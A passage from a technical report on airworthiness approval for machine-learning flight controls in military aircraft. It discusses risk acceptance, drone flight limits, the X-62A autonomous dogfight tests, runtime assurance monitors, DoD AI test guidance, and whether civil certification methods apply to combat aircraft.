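In September 2025 the Air Force Test Center (2025) allowed its chief engineers, for up to a year, to sign flight releases for test-aircraft modifications that comply with the handbook. If a modification fell short of any section, the draft release went to the center's director of engineering. Because of the section 15 shortfall, a learned function that supports a safety-critical task would normally have needed the director's signature.

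Under British policy, a risk to life is acceptable only if it is tolerable and also "as low as reasonably practicable". A team must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. For example, it could not leave out a cheap and effective monitor, even if the risk without it were tolerable.

### Uncrewed aircraft

Drones carry no crew, so the US and Britain both concentrate on the risk to other people. The US policy drops the risk to aircrew but still requires someone to accept the risks to people on the ground, property and the environment. For British drones outside full certification, the MAA bases the level of scrutiny on the aircraft's technical characteristics, its intended use and the risk to people who aren't operating it. If an adaptive system leaves a gap in the evidence, the team may have to compensate for it with a safety net, a manual override,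 a "kill" switch or limits on where the drone flies.

Such limits can reduce risk more than improving the model can. Suppose a learned controller crashes a drone once in 1,000 hours and each crash endangers an area of 100 square metres. The drone would hit someone about once in 100 million hours over a range with one person per 10 square kilometres, but about once in 2,500 hours over a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre and no shelter. Approval to fly over the range therefore depends on keeping the drone inside it, which a conventional system should enforce.

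The Test Center uses a simpler route for some small drones when there is a compelling military need and engineers can't reasonably assess the design. The engineers instead review the drone's configuration, manuals, planned use, limitations, safety procedures and flight history. Someone still has to accept the risk before the center issues a flight release. If the drone has a learned controller, its flight history needs careful interpretation, because any hours flown before the last retraining were flown with a different model.

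### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and test new flight controls. Machine-learning agents controlled its flight path on 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, in a programme run by the research agency DARPA (DefenseScoop, 2024). The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

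Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the agent independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to do so during the dogfights. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft always carries a safety pilot when it flies autonomously, as it did in May 2024 with the Secretary of the Air Force in the front seat. But a pilot is a weak defence at close range, because covering 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour takes about 1.1 seconds, which is hardly enough time to notice a wrong turn and take over. At that distance, protection has to be automatic or built into the flight plan.

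The X-62A also has an automatic system of "safety trips". An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said that it lets engineers fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. This is possible because permission to fly depends on the protection around the agent rather than on an examination of each new network, which no authority could complete in a few hours.

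*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned, narrowly limited flight test in which a neural network would control a wingman in formation. A human would fly the aircraft into and out of the test range, and every scenario would be planned and simulated beforehand. A runtime assurance system would prevent collisions, the aircraft's own safety trips would provide a second layer of protection, and a safety pilot would be ready to take control. The researchers describe their analysis as a subset of what an operational system would need.

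Kohler's article presents the dogfights as proof that "non-deterministic" AI can be used safely in aerospace. They are good evidence that a well-protected test can be safe, but they did not certify the agents. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights didn't test a single fixed system. Even if one unchanged agent had flown 21 dogfights without intervention, that would show with 95% confidence only that it needs intervention on fewer than about 13% of flights. Kohler also doesn't report how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent.

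The conditions were also favourable. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the X-62A doesn't use real-world sensors or face contested environments or uncooperative adversaries, and that its AI flies only air-to-air missions. The flights therefore don't show how an agent would handle a false radar track or a jammed signal.

Later flights tested a more refined form of protection. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that supervised a human pilot aboard the X-62A. The system repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the safety margin shrinks, it mixes the backup command into the pilot's command. For example, if the pilot asks for 0 g and the backup manoeuvre needs 4 g, a mix of three parts pilot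 to one part backup gives 1 g. The pilot keeps some control until the backup takes over completely.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024, the system kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. This is encouraging for learned agents because the supervisor doesn't require information about how its pilot makes decisions. But an agent may give commands that no human would try, and the mathematical guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft flies. Guardrails also can't detect whether an agent is pursuing the right aircraft.

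### What the test guidebook asks for

The Pentagon applies its AI principles to American aircraft mainly through testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists them among the policies testers have to support, and gives far more practical advice than AA-22-02. The guidebook is guidance for government test teams, and it predates the January 2026 strategy.

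The department asks testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods. Traditionally, testers choose a set of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. For example, a team might test the runway model with the sun at 10°, 20° and 30° and get good results each time. If a reflection makes the model fail between 13° and 16°, the team will miss it. The guidebook recommends adding searches in which each result determines the next test, and mathematical proofs where they are feasible.

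Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce. A crew can fly the same approach twice, but the camera will never record exactly the same pixels. Testers should therefore save the network's raw inputs, since a frozen network will normally repeat its error when they replay the recording.

The department considers the average time between failures an inadequate measure of reliability, because software doesn't wear out and a model's errors are unpredictable in timing and size. It wants new measures and a record of the system's entire performance history. Testers should also check that developers are optimising what the mission needs. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose contractor is rewarded only for catching attacks, and which raises so many false alarms that nobody can use it.

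Where runtime assurance protects a model, testers have to verify the whole arrangement:

- the monitor recognises in real time when the model is unreliable;
- control passes to the alternative and back promptly and dependably;
- the alternative can do the job in the situations where it takes over;
- the parts don't produce harmful behaviour together;
- a human who serves as the alternative is not too tired, inattentive or slow;
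- the aircraft can supply enough power and cooling.

For the third check, which is easy to neglect, testers should try a conventional autopilot in the turbulence that made the network fail, because it might fly well in calm air but poorly there too.

### Whether civil methods transfer

Military authorities already use civil evidence. Under the US policy, a military authority can base its approval on an FAA certification if it resolves any differences in configuration, flight profile, intended use and environment. If the FAA approved a traffic detector, a military training aircraft could probably use it on ordinary flights. In close formation, however, another aircraft is always nearby and the detector might warn the pilot constantly, so the military team would have to test that use separately.

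*Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) examines how far civil methods fit military aircraft, using a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling as the case study. Refuelling suits the civil approach because both aircraft are cooperating. Engineers can define the aircraft's positions, the lighting and the weather, collect data, and test a frozen model much as they would for a runway camera. Air combat and target identification are harder because an adversary is trying to make the model fail.

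If an enemy could make one encounter in ten happen in low-sun glare, the traffic detector's miss rate would rise from 0.25% to 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%. If an enemy could create 20 such conditions, testing each one separately against a miss-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 60,000 encounters instead of 2,995.

The preference for frozen models also has a drawback in war. Once an enemy finds a pattern that defeats the model, that pattern will work on every aircraft until the developers install a new version. One remedy is to prepare the retraining and retesting procedure in peacetime, and to have a simpler fallback ready for use while the new version is trained and tested. Allowing the model to learn in combat would be a poor alternative, because the enemy could then influence what it learned.

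Military need can justify accepting more risk, but only where the system brings a benefit. Suppose ground fire brings down 2% of helicopter flights on a dangerous route, and a learned missile-warning system would halve that. Suppose also that its false alarms cause violent manoeuvres that crash 1 flight in 1,000. The system would cut losses on that route from 2% to about 1.1%, so it is worth using there despite a crash rate that no civil authority would allow. But if the unit flies 50 training flights for every combat flight, leaving the system on during training would destroy more than five times as many helicopters as it saves in combat. The approval should therefore restrict the system to flights under threat, and crews should practise with it in a simulator.

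In an emergency that leaves no time for an assessment or approval, the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) lets commanders fly the mission while taking prudent steps to reduce the risk. This is reasonable when a pilot is asked to fly a damaged aircraft out of danger, because people can judge the damage and the danger of staying. But a commander may have no sound estimate of the risk when a brittle model operates in untested conditions. The flight release should therefore list the conditions that testers have covered and the failures they found, so that a commander can at least tell when the aircraft is leaving the tested conditions.
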